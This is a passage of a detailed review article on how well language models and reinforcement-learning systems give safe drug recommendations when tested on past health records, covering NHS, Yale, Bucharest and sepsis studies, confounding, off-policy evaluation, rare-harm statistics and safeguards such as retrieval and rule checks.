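The clinician read only one answer per patient, and another run of the model might have received a different grade. The researchers ran the model ten times on the same patients and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55, and only 14% of patients got consistent scores. The scoring model was much more consistent, so most of the variation came from the first model's reviews.

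The model was more consistent about whether to flag a patient at all, at least for patients it had already flagged. It flagged them again 96.4% of the time, but patients it had not flagged stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At that rate, a second run would flag about 22 of the 59 patients whom both the model and the clinician had judged to have no problem. If the clinician was right about these patients, the second run would falsely flag at least 31% of the 71 patients the clinician had cleared, compared with the 17% that the study reports. If the clinician was wrong about some of them, the model missed their problems the first time, and its detection rate was below the reported 100%.

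Anchoring is very likely here, but the calculation by Normand and colleagues doesn't give its size. They treat the model's rate of agreement with itself (87.8%) as a ceiling on its accuracy and attribute the rest of its 95.7% agreement with the clinician to anchoring, which would make the effect at least 7.9 percentage points. But a model can agree with a clinician more often than it agrees with itself. For example, a model that correctly flags a patient in nine runs out of ten agrees with a correct clinician 90% of the time, while two of its runs agree with each other only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

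The study also relies on one clinician's opinion. The clinician disagreed with the safety indicators in 22 of the 73 cases the indicators had flagged, although experts had written those rules. Another clinician might well have agreed with the rules more or less often. At least one of the model's supposed errors looks debatable. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries), and the clinician marked this wrong because her predicted risk was below the 10% threshold for treatment. In England that threshold is for people who don't yet have heart disease.

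#### More drugs, worse reviews

The model did worse on the patients who most need a medication review. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. These three factors are so closely related that the study can't separate their effects, and together they explain only 10% of the variation between patients. Scores may have fallen partly because people on few drugs are more likely to have no problems to flag, in which case the model gets a full score by flagging nothing.

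The same pattern makes it hard to use the model to choose which patients to review. To estimate how it would perform in the general population, the researchers looked at patients who had broken no safety rule, and the model flagged 46.3% of them. If that rate held across the region, it would flag nearly a million adults. The clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags graded in this group. Either two in five adults have a prescribing problem that needs action, or the threshold for "needs action" was low and the clinician accepted it. In both cases, the list would be too long for the NHS, which already lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews.

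#### Would a newer model do better?

The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than gpt-oss-120b, and the study's comparison suggests they would do better. Under automatic scoring, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459, its smaller sibling gpt-oss-20b 0.334, and Google's Gemma 3 27B 0.196. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training, reached 0.239, so general ability mattered more than medical training. Longer reasoning did not help gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 at its highest reasoning setting, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding a line describing the patient as White, Asian or Black barely changed the average score.

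A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about what Monomil XL contains and when to reduce a drug slowly, but coded records don't show that a hospital supplies a patient's insulin, or that a family and its doctor have agreed to stop preventive treatment. These records had no clinical notes and incomplete hospital data. The researchers gave the model one attempt at each answer, with no way to request more information, and had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data. A newer model that could read the notes and request missing information would be a different system, and nobody has yet tested one on these patients.

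### Two other tests on hospital records

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), a Yale study, tested whether a model could find drugs that older emergency patients should stop taking. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's first choice of antibiotic with the doctors' choice at a hospital in Bucharest. The three studies define a right answer quite differently, which affects how far their results can confirm one another.

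| Study | Model | Records | What decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normand and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 277 general-practice patients | One clinician, who graded the model's answers |
| *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* | GPT-4o | 92 emergency patients, 626 drugs | Medical students, with physicians settling disagreements |
| Antonie and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 493 hospital admissions | Rules that the research team wrote |

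#### Finding a rule and applying it

Deprescribing means stopping, under supervision, drugs whose risks outweigh their benefits. Expert groups publish long lists of deprescribing criteria, but few emergency doctors have time to work through them. The Yale researchers took 180 criteria from three of these lists. A panel of six physicians and a pharmacist rated them, and the researchers kept the 81 that concerned serious risks and could be checked against a record by computer. Their patients were 65 or older, took at least five drugs, and had come to the emergency department in early 2022.

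GPT-4o assessed each drug in two steps. It first used only the patient's drug list and the criteria to determine whether any criterion concerned the drug. It then used the patient's history, test results, latest progress note and discharge summary to determine whether the criterion applied to that patient.

GPT-4o did well at the first step, linking drugs to criteria. Of the drugs it linked to a criterion, 83% did have one, and it found 90% of all the drugs that had one. At the second step, 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct, and it found 76% of the drugs that patients should have stopped. It recommended stopping 11.6% of all drugs, while the medical students recommended stopping 1.9%. When GPT-4o and the students disagreed, physicians judged GPT-4o significantly better at the first step and somewhat worse at the second, though the second difference could be due to chance.

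This study found the same problem as the NHS study, in another country, with another model and with notes included. GPT-4o recognised that a rule was relevant but misjudged whether it fitted the patient, often filling a gap in the record with a guess. The criteria advise stopping thiazides, a kind of diuretic, when a patient's blood salts are seriously disturbed. GPT-4o had no current salt levels for one patient but recommended stopping the drug because the patient had kidney disease, which can disturb them. It also recommended stopping warfarin for a patient whose blood was clotting slowly, after assuming a bleeding disorder. Warfarin is meant to slow clotting, and the patient's result was in the intended range. The most dangerous advice was to stop a blood thinner in a patient who had recently had a clot, which for Mrs Hale would mean going without heparin.

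The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's confidence could separate good recommendations from bad, so that a clinician would need to review only the doubtful cases. They asked it about each drug five times and combined the answers. Its confidence never fell below 54.5%, even when it was wrong, and leaving out the least confident answers raised its F1 for stopping drugs only from 0.62 to 0.73.

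The reference standard is weaker than the physicians' involvement suggests. They reviewed only the 126 disagreements between GPT-4o and the students, so a mistake that both made counted as correct. In a trial on 75 drugs, the students had agreed only weakly with each other about which drugs to stop (a kappa of 0.33).

A narrower task may be easier. *RxReduce* (Michaels, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers only proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid and which many people take for longer than they need. The system summarises the patient's notes, retrieves the relevant passages, and recommends that the patient continue, deprescribe or stop. It reached an F1 of 0.84. GPT-4o scored 0.58 for stopping drugs in the Yale study, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the Yale study covered every oral drug a patient took and used different patients and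 questions.

#### First-choice antibiotics in Bucharest

Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. A broad-spectrum drug, which kills many kinds, is the safer choice for the individual patient, but heavy use promotes resistance. Antonie and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 structured data from the first 24 hours of 493 admissions between 2020 and 2024, along with a summary of which bacteria were common and resistant at the hospital. Nearly two-thirds of the patients had pneumonia.

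The team's rules cover three kinds of broad-spectrum treatment: carbapenems, drugs against *Pseudomonas*, and drugs against MRSA. Using any of these counted as a violation unless the record showed a reason, such as severe illness or resistant bacteria found earlier. The doctors broke a rule in 17.0% of admissions and GPT-5.2 in 4.9%. Only the doctors broke a rule in 76 admissions, and only the model did in 16.

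The rules penalise treatment that is too broad but not treatment that is too narrow. GPT-5.2 recommended no antibiotic for five patients whose doctors had prescribed one, a recommendation that can't break any of the rules. The rules don't check for allergies either, so amoxicillin for Mrs Hale's pneumonia would have passed. Antonie and colleagues say their result measures agreement with the rules and is not evidence of better or safer care.

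Laboratory cultures offer a more independent check, but they exist for only 158 of the patients. GPT-5.2's choice was active against the bacteria in 110 of these cases and the doctors' in 97. This suggests that the model's narrower choices generally didn't miss the infection. But patients with a positive culture aren't typical, and the comparison favours the model because some of its data came from later in the first day than the doctor's decision, and the summary of local bacteria could include samples from later in the same year.

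In 70% of admissions, GPT-5.2 and the doctors chose no antibiotic in common. A benchmark that treated the recorded prescription as the correct answer would have scored the model zero for all of these patients, but the model did at least as well as the doctors when judged by the team's rules and the culture results. This is the clearest example in these studies of how much a model's apparent safety depends on the reference used to judge it.

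The Bucharest result is consistent with the other two, though it looks far better. Both the NHS model and GPT-4o did best when a written rule covered the problem, and the Bucharest team graded GPT-5.2 entirely by written rules. Neither the rules nor the data could capture what a doctor noticed at the bedside. A patient who looked sicker than the test results suggested may have had good reason to receive a broad-spectrum drug that the study counts as a violation.

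## What can past records show about patient safety?

In Bucharest, GPT-5.2 and the doctors chose no antibiotic in common for 70% of patients. The records can't show whose choices were better for those patients, because they all received the doctors' drugs. No patient's record contains the counterfactual, which is the outcome that would have followed a different treatment. If Mrs Hale recovers on heparin, her chart doesn't show whether she would have recovered on another drug or on none.

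Agreement with the recorded prescription measures how closely a model imitates the doctors. A model that copied them perfectly would also copy their mistakes, such as continuing metformin after a patient's kidneys had failed. A model's score falls whenever it disagrees with the doctors, whether it has made an error or avoided one. LAMO, FLAME and *RES-MR* all learn from recorded drug lists, not from what happened to the patients afterwards. Kang and colleagues train on invented records they call "counterfactual", but those records contain a made-up illness and prescription with no outcome.

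Records often include outcomes, such as deaths and readmissions, so researchers can compare patients who received a drug with patients who didn't. But doctors don't prescribe drugs at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their outcomes.

### How a good drug can look deadly

Suppose a drug cuts mortality by a fifth, from 30% to 24% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 8% among mildly ill patients. Doctors at a hospital with 1,000 patients of each kind give the drug to 800 of the severely ill and 200 of the mildly ill.

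| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 192 (24%) | 16 (8%) | 208 (20.8%) |
| Patients not given the drug | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) | 140 (14.0%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet mortality is 20.8% with it and 14.0% without it because the patients who received it were mostly the ones already likely to die. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a drug also affects the outcome.

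The remedy is to compare patients with the same severity of illness. If all 2,000 patients had received the drug, 240 severe and 80 mild patients would have died, or 16% of the total. If none had received it, 300 severe and 100 mild patients would have died, or 20%. This method, called standardising, recovers the drug's true benefit exactly in this example.

Adjusting for severity works only because the record shows who was severely ill. Suppose the chart identifies only half of the severe patients and lists the rest as mild. The same calculation then gives 20% mortality with the drug and 16.7% without it, so the drug still looks harmful after adjustment. Doctors create this kind of gap when they treat a patient based on how ill the patient looks but don't record that impression. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

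### Weighting patients and imitating a trial

Real patients differ in many ways besides severity, so researchers often use inverse-propensity weighting instead. They estimate each patient's chance of receiving the treatment they got, then count the patient as one divided by that chance. In the example, a severe patient had an 80% chance of getting the drug, so each treated severe patient counts as 1.25 people. A treated mild patient had a 20% chance and counts as five. The 192 deaths among treated severe patients become 240, and the 16 among treated mild patients become 80, for the same total of 320 in 2,000.

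The review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists the assumptions that such methods share. One is exchangeability, which means that among patients who look alike in the record, who got the drug must be a matter of chance. The partly recorded severity described above violates this assumption, and no statistical test can confirm that it holds.

Positivity requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors never give metformin to people in kidney failure, their records can't show how dangerous it is for them. If doctors give it to one such patient in 500, weighting counts that patient as 500 people, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that patient lived.

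Consistency requires the recorded treatment to be well defined and actually given. A record that lists both preventive and treatment doses only as "heparin" does not meet this requirement, and neither does an order that no nurse carried out.

Target trial emulation makes the study design more rigorous by having researchers first write the protocol of the trial they would run if they could. The protocol sets out who may enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome to count. Researchers then look for patients in the records who fit it. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (Talukdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of the newer ways to learn about drug effects when randomized trials are slow, expensive and closed to many ordinary patients. For Mrs Hale, the protocol might admit adults with a new leg clot and failing kidneys, compare heparin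 with enoxaparin started within a day of diagnosis, and count major bleeds over the next 30 days.

Fixing the start of follow-up prevents a common mistake. Suppose a researcher compares patients who received warfarin at some point in their hospital stay with those who never did. Anyone who died on the first day, before a doctor could start warfarin, falls into the second group, so warfarin appears to save lives. Starting follow-up at diagnosis for every patient, and grouping patients by what doctors did in a short window afterward, largely removes this error. Unrecorded differences in severity remain a problem because treatment isn't randomly assigned, as it would be in a trial.

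Emulation also needs a few clearly defined treatments with many patients on each. A system like FLAME proposes about 27 drugs out of 151, and possibly no patient in the database received that exact list.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how patients would have fared under a new policy, using data from doctors who followed their own. A policy is a rule that picks a treatment for a patient in any given condition.

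In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain the most common approach, importance sampling, which extends the weighting above to a series of decisions. For each decision, the researcher divides the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received by the doctors' probability of choosing it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay.

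Multiplying the weights causes problems when there are many decisions. Suppose the new policy always picks one option and doctors pick the same option half the time. Each match doubles a patient's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. The average intensive care stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data has 13 decisions. By the end of such a stay, about one patient in 8,192 still has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 8,192. The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients the estimate depends on, can therefore be tiny even in a huge database.

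The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the eventual outcome of each action, then use its predictions to score the policy. Fitted Q-evaluation is a common version. This approach uses all the patients' data and gives steadier estimates, but it has to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely chose. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches, using the weights to correct the model's predictions. None of these methods can correct for factors that influenced doctors' choices but aren't in the data.

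### The AI Clinician

The best-known test of these ideas concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they don't know the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to look for better doses. Although their system is not a language model, they had the same problem of judging new treatment choices from old records.

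Researchers trained the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, on 80% of 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III. They sorted each four-hour block of a patient's data into one of 750 states and each pair of doses into one of 25 actions. Survival for 90 days scored +100 and death −100, and the system calculated which action had the highest expected score in each state. The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The estimated average score was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses it recommended. Imperial College London announced the result under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

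#### Why giving no drugs scored well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of not giving fluids or vasopressors to any patient scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

The developers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that when importance sampling scores a no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received either treatment, so the score came only from the healthiest patients. They argued that their own system didn't benefit from this, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their explanation is right, and their argument shows that the AI Clinician was not simply a no-drug policy, but the patients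 whose doctors matched it at every step may still have been atypical.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already measured this problem on a similar model. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients in MIMIC-III had any weight in the estimate. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action gave weight to only 167 patients.

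A doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but the prediction model inside it was far too optimistic. The doctors' results scored about 30 points in this data, and the score would have been about 50 if no patients had died, yet the model predicted 70 for the learned policy.

#### Why matching doses proved little

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's recommendation has the same weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended for three policies: their learned policy, one that recommended random doses, and one that recommended no treatment. All three plots showed the lowest mortality where the gap was smallest. Sicker patients get larger doses, so when a policy mostly recommends small doses, the patients with large gaps tend to be very sick.

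The same thing happens with the invented drug above if the policy is never to give it. Mortality was 14.0% among patients whose treatment matched this policy and 20.8% among those who got the drug. Yet adopting the policy would raise the hospital's overall mortality from 17.4% to 20%.

#### What the model would have done to the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most seriously ill patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. With no data on similar patients who went untreated, the algorithm rated a rarely tried option as potentially better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique that raised the same concern, that rare treatments can have high but unreliable estimated values.

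Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and described a patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch while their model advised no treatment. The AI Clinician's developers objected that the critics had used a different model, only 5,366 patients, and one hand-picked example. That is fair, since one patient can't show how often the original system would do this. The developers also said they had limited the system to actions that doctors took reasonably often. By their count, though, doctors chose the recommended action no more than 5% of the time in 237 of the 750 states.

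The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The AI Clinician's developers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. Such a tool could improve care only where it disagrees with doctors, and the developers wrote that little can be inferred from those cases, whoever was right.

The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that a newer kind of algorithm was also sensitive to the input variables, the length of the time steps, the scoring of outcomes and the random seed. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the later sepsis models also depend on off-policy evaluation,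 so there is no reliable measure of how good they are.

### Have newer systems solved the problem?

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied a language model to the same 25 sepsis treatments. Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained on doctors' choices, reads 20 measurements as text and gives a probability for each treatment. The system draws eight suggestions from these probabilities, and a separate network trained on patient survival picks one. Because the probabilities are exact, researchers can apply off-policy evaluation to the language model, which they can't do with free-text advice.

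On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the system's estimated value was 0.881 and the doctors' was 0.667, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. This is weak evidence that the system would do better than the doctors, because the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients and a single patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The interval is narrow partly because the method falls back on a fitted model's predictions, and the calculation treats that model as fixed.

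The gain is also suspiciously large. If we ignore a small discount for longer stays, a value of 0.88 means that about 6% of patients would die, whereas 15.2% actually did. The AI Clinician's developers noted in 2018 that every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop a treatment that reduced sepsis deaths had failed, so better doses of two old treatments seem unlikely to more than halve them. A version of the new system without one of its filters scored 1.02, which is higher than the score would be if every patient survived.

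Pei and colleagues state that their figures are not treatment effects or changes in mortality. They also tested the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, after blending its choices with those of the local doctors to limit the weights. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Blending makes the estimate more trustworthy by bringing the policy closer to ordinary care. In Boston, replacing the language model with a simple numerical network produced similar estimates, so the language model wasn't the source of the gain.

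#### A gain that disappeared

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied which drugs, rather than which doses, to give after a stroke caused by a clot. Doctors choose between antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin and anticoagulants such as warfarin, often with a statin. Rhee trained reinforcement-learning policies, not language models, on data from 44,894 patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The outcome was a disability score from 0 to 6, measured three months later.

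One policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could account for the gain. But the disability score mostly reflects how severe the stroke was, and a model using only facts known before treatment explained 70% of its variation. Rhee subtracted the model's predicted disability so that the score measured whether patients did better or worse than expected. The gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

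The same thing happened with disability at one year, where a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. The original gain was equivalent to only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. The subtraction could have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to explain the lost gain. Rhee also compared the treatments directly using inverse-propensity weighting and found no significant difference in further strokes.

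The usual check missed the problem because it tests for hidden factors that influence the choice of treatment, and here the patient's initial condition was built into the outcome. Rhee proposes six checks for such studies. One requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients, and every policy below falls far short of that.

| Policy | Test patients | Effective sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
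| Learned sepsis policy (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Doctors' most common action (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
| Language-model sepsis policy (Pei and colleagues) | 500 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Stroke drug policy (Rhee) | 44,894 | – | 0.21% |

The definitions differ slightly because Gottesman and colleagues count every patient with a nonzero weight, while Pei and colleagues also adjust for unequal weights. The second row is the most discouraging, because even the fixed rule closest to ordinary practice fails the check. Reckless recommendations therefore can't explain all the failures. Systems that propose whole drug lists would do worse, because they choose among far more than 25 options.

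### Harm that never reaches the record

All these methods assume that the record shows what happened to the patient. Suppose furosemide and lisinopril together lower Mrs Hale's blood pressure so much that she faints at home. If she tells nobody, her record looks the same as if she hadn't fainted. If she goes to a different hospital, the harm is in a record that the researcher doesn't have.

Unrecorded harm matters more because it is spread unevenly across drugs and hospitals. People on warfarin have regular blood tests, which reveal problems early, while another drug can look safer because nobody monitors it. Albu and colleagues add that hospitals generally document care more carefully when the data feed national reports on quality. A rise in recorded harm after a hospital adopts a new tool could therefore mean more injuries or better record-keeping.

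When the notes are missing, researchers have to guess why a patient's treatment changed. A table of orders may show that a doctor stopped a drug on the fourth day without showing whether the patient had a rash, the infection had cleared, or the family had asked for less treatment. Of these, only the rash would be an adverse drug event.

Language models that search old records for harm have to recognise when the records don't contain the answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 750 questions about MIMIC-IV patients, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The allowed answers were yes, no, "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous". The best of 16 systems got 76.1% right, and all of them were more likely to give a firm answer when the record couldn't settle the question than to hold back when it could. Several other language models produced the reference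 answers, which were calibrated against clinicians on a sample, so the exact score is less certain than the direction of the error. An automated search for harm would probably report some findings where the record lacks the evidence to support them.

A subtler error arises when patients don't take the drugs they are prescribed. If one in five of the severely ill patients prescribed the drug in the example above never took it, mortality among those prescribed it would be 25.2% instead of 24%, and the drug would seem to prevent 4.8 deaths per 100 patients instead of six. A side effect that occurs in 10% of people who take the drug would likewise appear in 8% of those prescribed it. Rhee's stroke study has this limitation because it took treatment from the list of drugs at discharge and measured disability three months later.

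Counting only the patients who kept taking a drug makes it look safer than it is, because those who felt ill on it are more likely to have stopped.

### How rare a harm can hide

The clinician who graded the NHS system's advice for 277 patients judged none of its failures likely to cause a death. That result is compatible with a true rate of potentially fatal advice of about 1.1%, or one patient in 93, because at that rate a sample of 277 would contain no such cases about 5% of the time. When a sample contains no cases, dividing three by the number of patients gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level.

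| To make it unlikely that the rate is above | Patients needed, with no event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A 1.1% rate of potentially fatal advice would be intolerable for a tool that reviews many patients. Among 100,000 people like those in the NHS sample, about 1,100 would receive such advice. The true rate may well be zero or close to it, but the study was too small to establish that.

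Comparing a tool with doctors takes even more patients, because the drugs doctors prescribe cause some harm too. Suppose a serious reaction affects one patient in 1,000 under ordinary care and a tool doubles that rate. A study would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few retrospective studies in which clinicians review charts have included even 1,000 patients.

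The three-divided-by-n rule also assumes that every patient counts equally. If an off-policy estimate has an effective sample size of 25 and includes no deaths, the true death rate could still be about 11%. Even a database of 100,000 people provides little reassurance about rare harm if nearly all of them receive negligible weight in the estimate.

### What retrospective tests do well

Many dangerous recommendations can be recognised without knowing what would have happened if the patient had taken the drug. For example, a patient with a heparin allergy should not get heparin. Retrospective tests therefore suit known hazards such as allergies, kidney-function limits, duplicated drugs and severe interactions. They can test a model on thousands of these situations in a day, including combinations that a ward might see once a year, without exposing anybody to its mistakes. They can't find hazards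 that nobody has thought to check for.

Past records are also good for ruling out a model, because failures are more informative than clean results. Suppose a model recommends a contraindicated drug for 10 of 200 patients. The true rate is then very likely above 2.4%, which is high enough to reject the model for clinical use. If it made no such errors in those 200 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Gottesman and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether a treatment policy makes sense. A policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients can fail that test, however high its estimated value.

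Large databases allow comparisons between patient groups that a small trial can't make, for example between patients with healthy and failing kidneys, or between people on three drugs and people on fifteen. These comparisons are safest when they concern the model's errors, because comparing treatment benefit brings back the problems of confounding. Rhee found that the learned policy seemed to offer more benefit at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it more often, but this pattern disappeared after correcting for initial severity. The possible benefit remained larger for severe strokes, which Rhee treats as a reason to include those patients in a trial. Zhao warns that a noisy estimate showing no difference between small groups is not evidence that a model treats them equally.

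Researchers can also test a model on records from other hospitals and later years before anyone uses it there, as the LAMO team did. A drop in accuracy on those records is a useful warning. Zhao points out that splitting one hospital's patients at random hides changes in practice, because the training and test patients share the same doctors and period.

A good result in another setting is weaker evidence for a treatment policy than for a model that only predicts. Once doctors follow new advice, their patients end up in conditions that are rare in the old records. If doctors followed a tool's advice to give less fluid to everyone with sepsis, its next recommendation would be for patients unlike those it was trained on.

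## Which safeguards reduce dangerous recommendations?

Researchers have tried to reduce dangerous recommendations by adding safeguards around the language model. Some systems look up drug warnings before the model answers, limit what it may propose, or have a second model criticise the first. Others withhold answers when confidence is low, or remind the model to be careful. The evidence for all these safeguards comes from old health records, invented cases and exam-style questions.

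### Looking up the warning first

A model may not have learned that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, or may recall this incorrectly. Retrieval can supply the warning by searching a trusted database for entries relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt.

*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval with GPT-4o mini and South Korea's official lists of contraindicated drugs. The program searches for entries once by meaning and once by wording, then ranks the combined results. The test used 300 questions in Korean, such as whether a pregnant woman can take a particular tablet. The correct answer to half of them is no.

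| Question about | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Dangers called safe, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 of 50 |
| Children | 50% | 92% | 6 of 50 |
| Two drugs together | 51% | 79% | 21 of 50 |

The paper's abstract gives 89% for drug pairs, but its count of individual answers supports the 79% in the table.

Adding retrieval raised accuracy a lot and removed nearly all the false alarms, but the system then classified two in five dangerous pairs as safe. GPT-4o mini alone probably missed hardly any of them, because its accuracy of 51% and F1 of 0.67 are consistent only if it labeled almost every pair contraindicated. Such labeling is useless as advice, though it errs on the side of caution.

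The database lists only contraindications, so the system concludes that a drug is safe when a search finds nothing, even if the search missed a relevant entry. Searching for a pair of drugs is harder than searching for one because the right entry has to match both. An exact lookup by active ingredient would probably miss fewer pairs than a search for similar text.

The questions also state the risk outright, for example by asking whether metformin is safe in kidney failure. Nobody would ask Mrs Hale's system that. It would have to pick up her kidney result first, because a search based on her leg clot would not bring up the warning.

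### Rules for the drug and the dose

Developers can put a safety rule in the prompt, where the model may or may not follow it, or use code to apply the rule to the model's answer. An interaction budget works the second way when a program assembles the drug list.

*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that recommends antibiotics for hospital patients with pneumonia. Its prompt includes the patient's admission notes and seven blood results for the liver and kidneys, the five most similar past patients with their antibiotics, relevant guideline passages, and rules written by doctors. The rules cover contraindications, drug combinations and dose changes for patients with poor liver or kidney function. Two respiratory physicians reviewed each patient's records and decided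 the correct treatment. Their decisions are a better reference than the antibiotic orders in the records.

The team built the system at one Beijing hospital and tested it on 70 patients there, then on 98 from a second Beijing hospital. The table gives F1 scores with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. In the last column, the dose, frequency and route also had to match.

| Hospital | What the model received | Drug | Drug and dose |
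|---|---|---|---|
| First | Patient's data only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| First | Data and similar patients | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| First | Data and guidelines | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| First | Data and rules | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| First | Everything except rules | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| First | Everything | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Second | Patient's data only | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Second | Everything | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The rules helped more than either of the other additions on its own, and removing them from the full system lowered the dose score more than the drug score. With only 70 patients, the exact ranking of the parts is uncertain, but the gain over the model without additions is too large to be due to chance.

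The system did better at the external hospital, although systems usually do worse at a new site. Zhang and colleagues point out that this hospital's prescriptions were simpler. Quinolones, the family that includes levofloxacin, made up 72% of its antibiotics, and patients received barely more than one antibiotic each. Recommending the most common quinolone to every patient might also have scored well there, but the study compares the system only with bare language models. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one other hospital in the same city, with fairly easy cases.

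Physicians also reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 safe but not ideal and two potentially unsafe. In both unsafe cases, the system had not properly accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function, although its prompt contained rules for this. Code that compared each dose with the patient's kidney test results could have blocked an overdose regardless of what the model wrote. Such code would still need the right data, and the hospital records had no reliable body weights, so the system could not fully check doses that depend on weight.

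#### What passes the rules

In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), a different team from the one behind NOHARM, enforced their rules in code. Five automatic checks cover an answer's format, completeness, use of tools, compliance with the limits of the model's authority, and consistency across variations of a case. If an answer fails, the system prompts the model to repair it. If the repair also fails, the system can withhold the answer and send the case to a clinician.

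One study applied the checks to Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios built from patients' visits to three American hospitals. Without the checks, 24.9% of answers broke a rule. With them, no rule-breaking answers reached the user when a clinician could take over withheld cases, and the rate was 2.4% when no clinician was available. The results depended heavily on the model. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 44% to 50% without a clinician. With one, it fell below 3%, but the system delivered fewer than half of Qwen's answers, and staff would have had to handle the rest.

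An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the 70B model's cases without knowing which had passed. Of 30 answers that passed every check, the physician rated five (17%) potentially harmful, two of them catastrophic. The errors were a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, none of which the rules addressed. The 17% estimate is imprecise (7% to 34%) because it rests on one physician's ratings of 30 answers, but it is still a strong reason not to treat compliance with rules as a measure of safety.

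### A second model as critic

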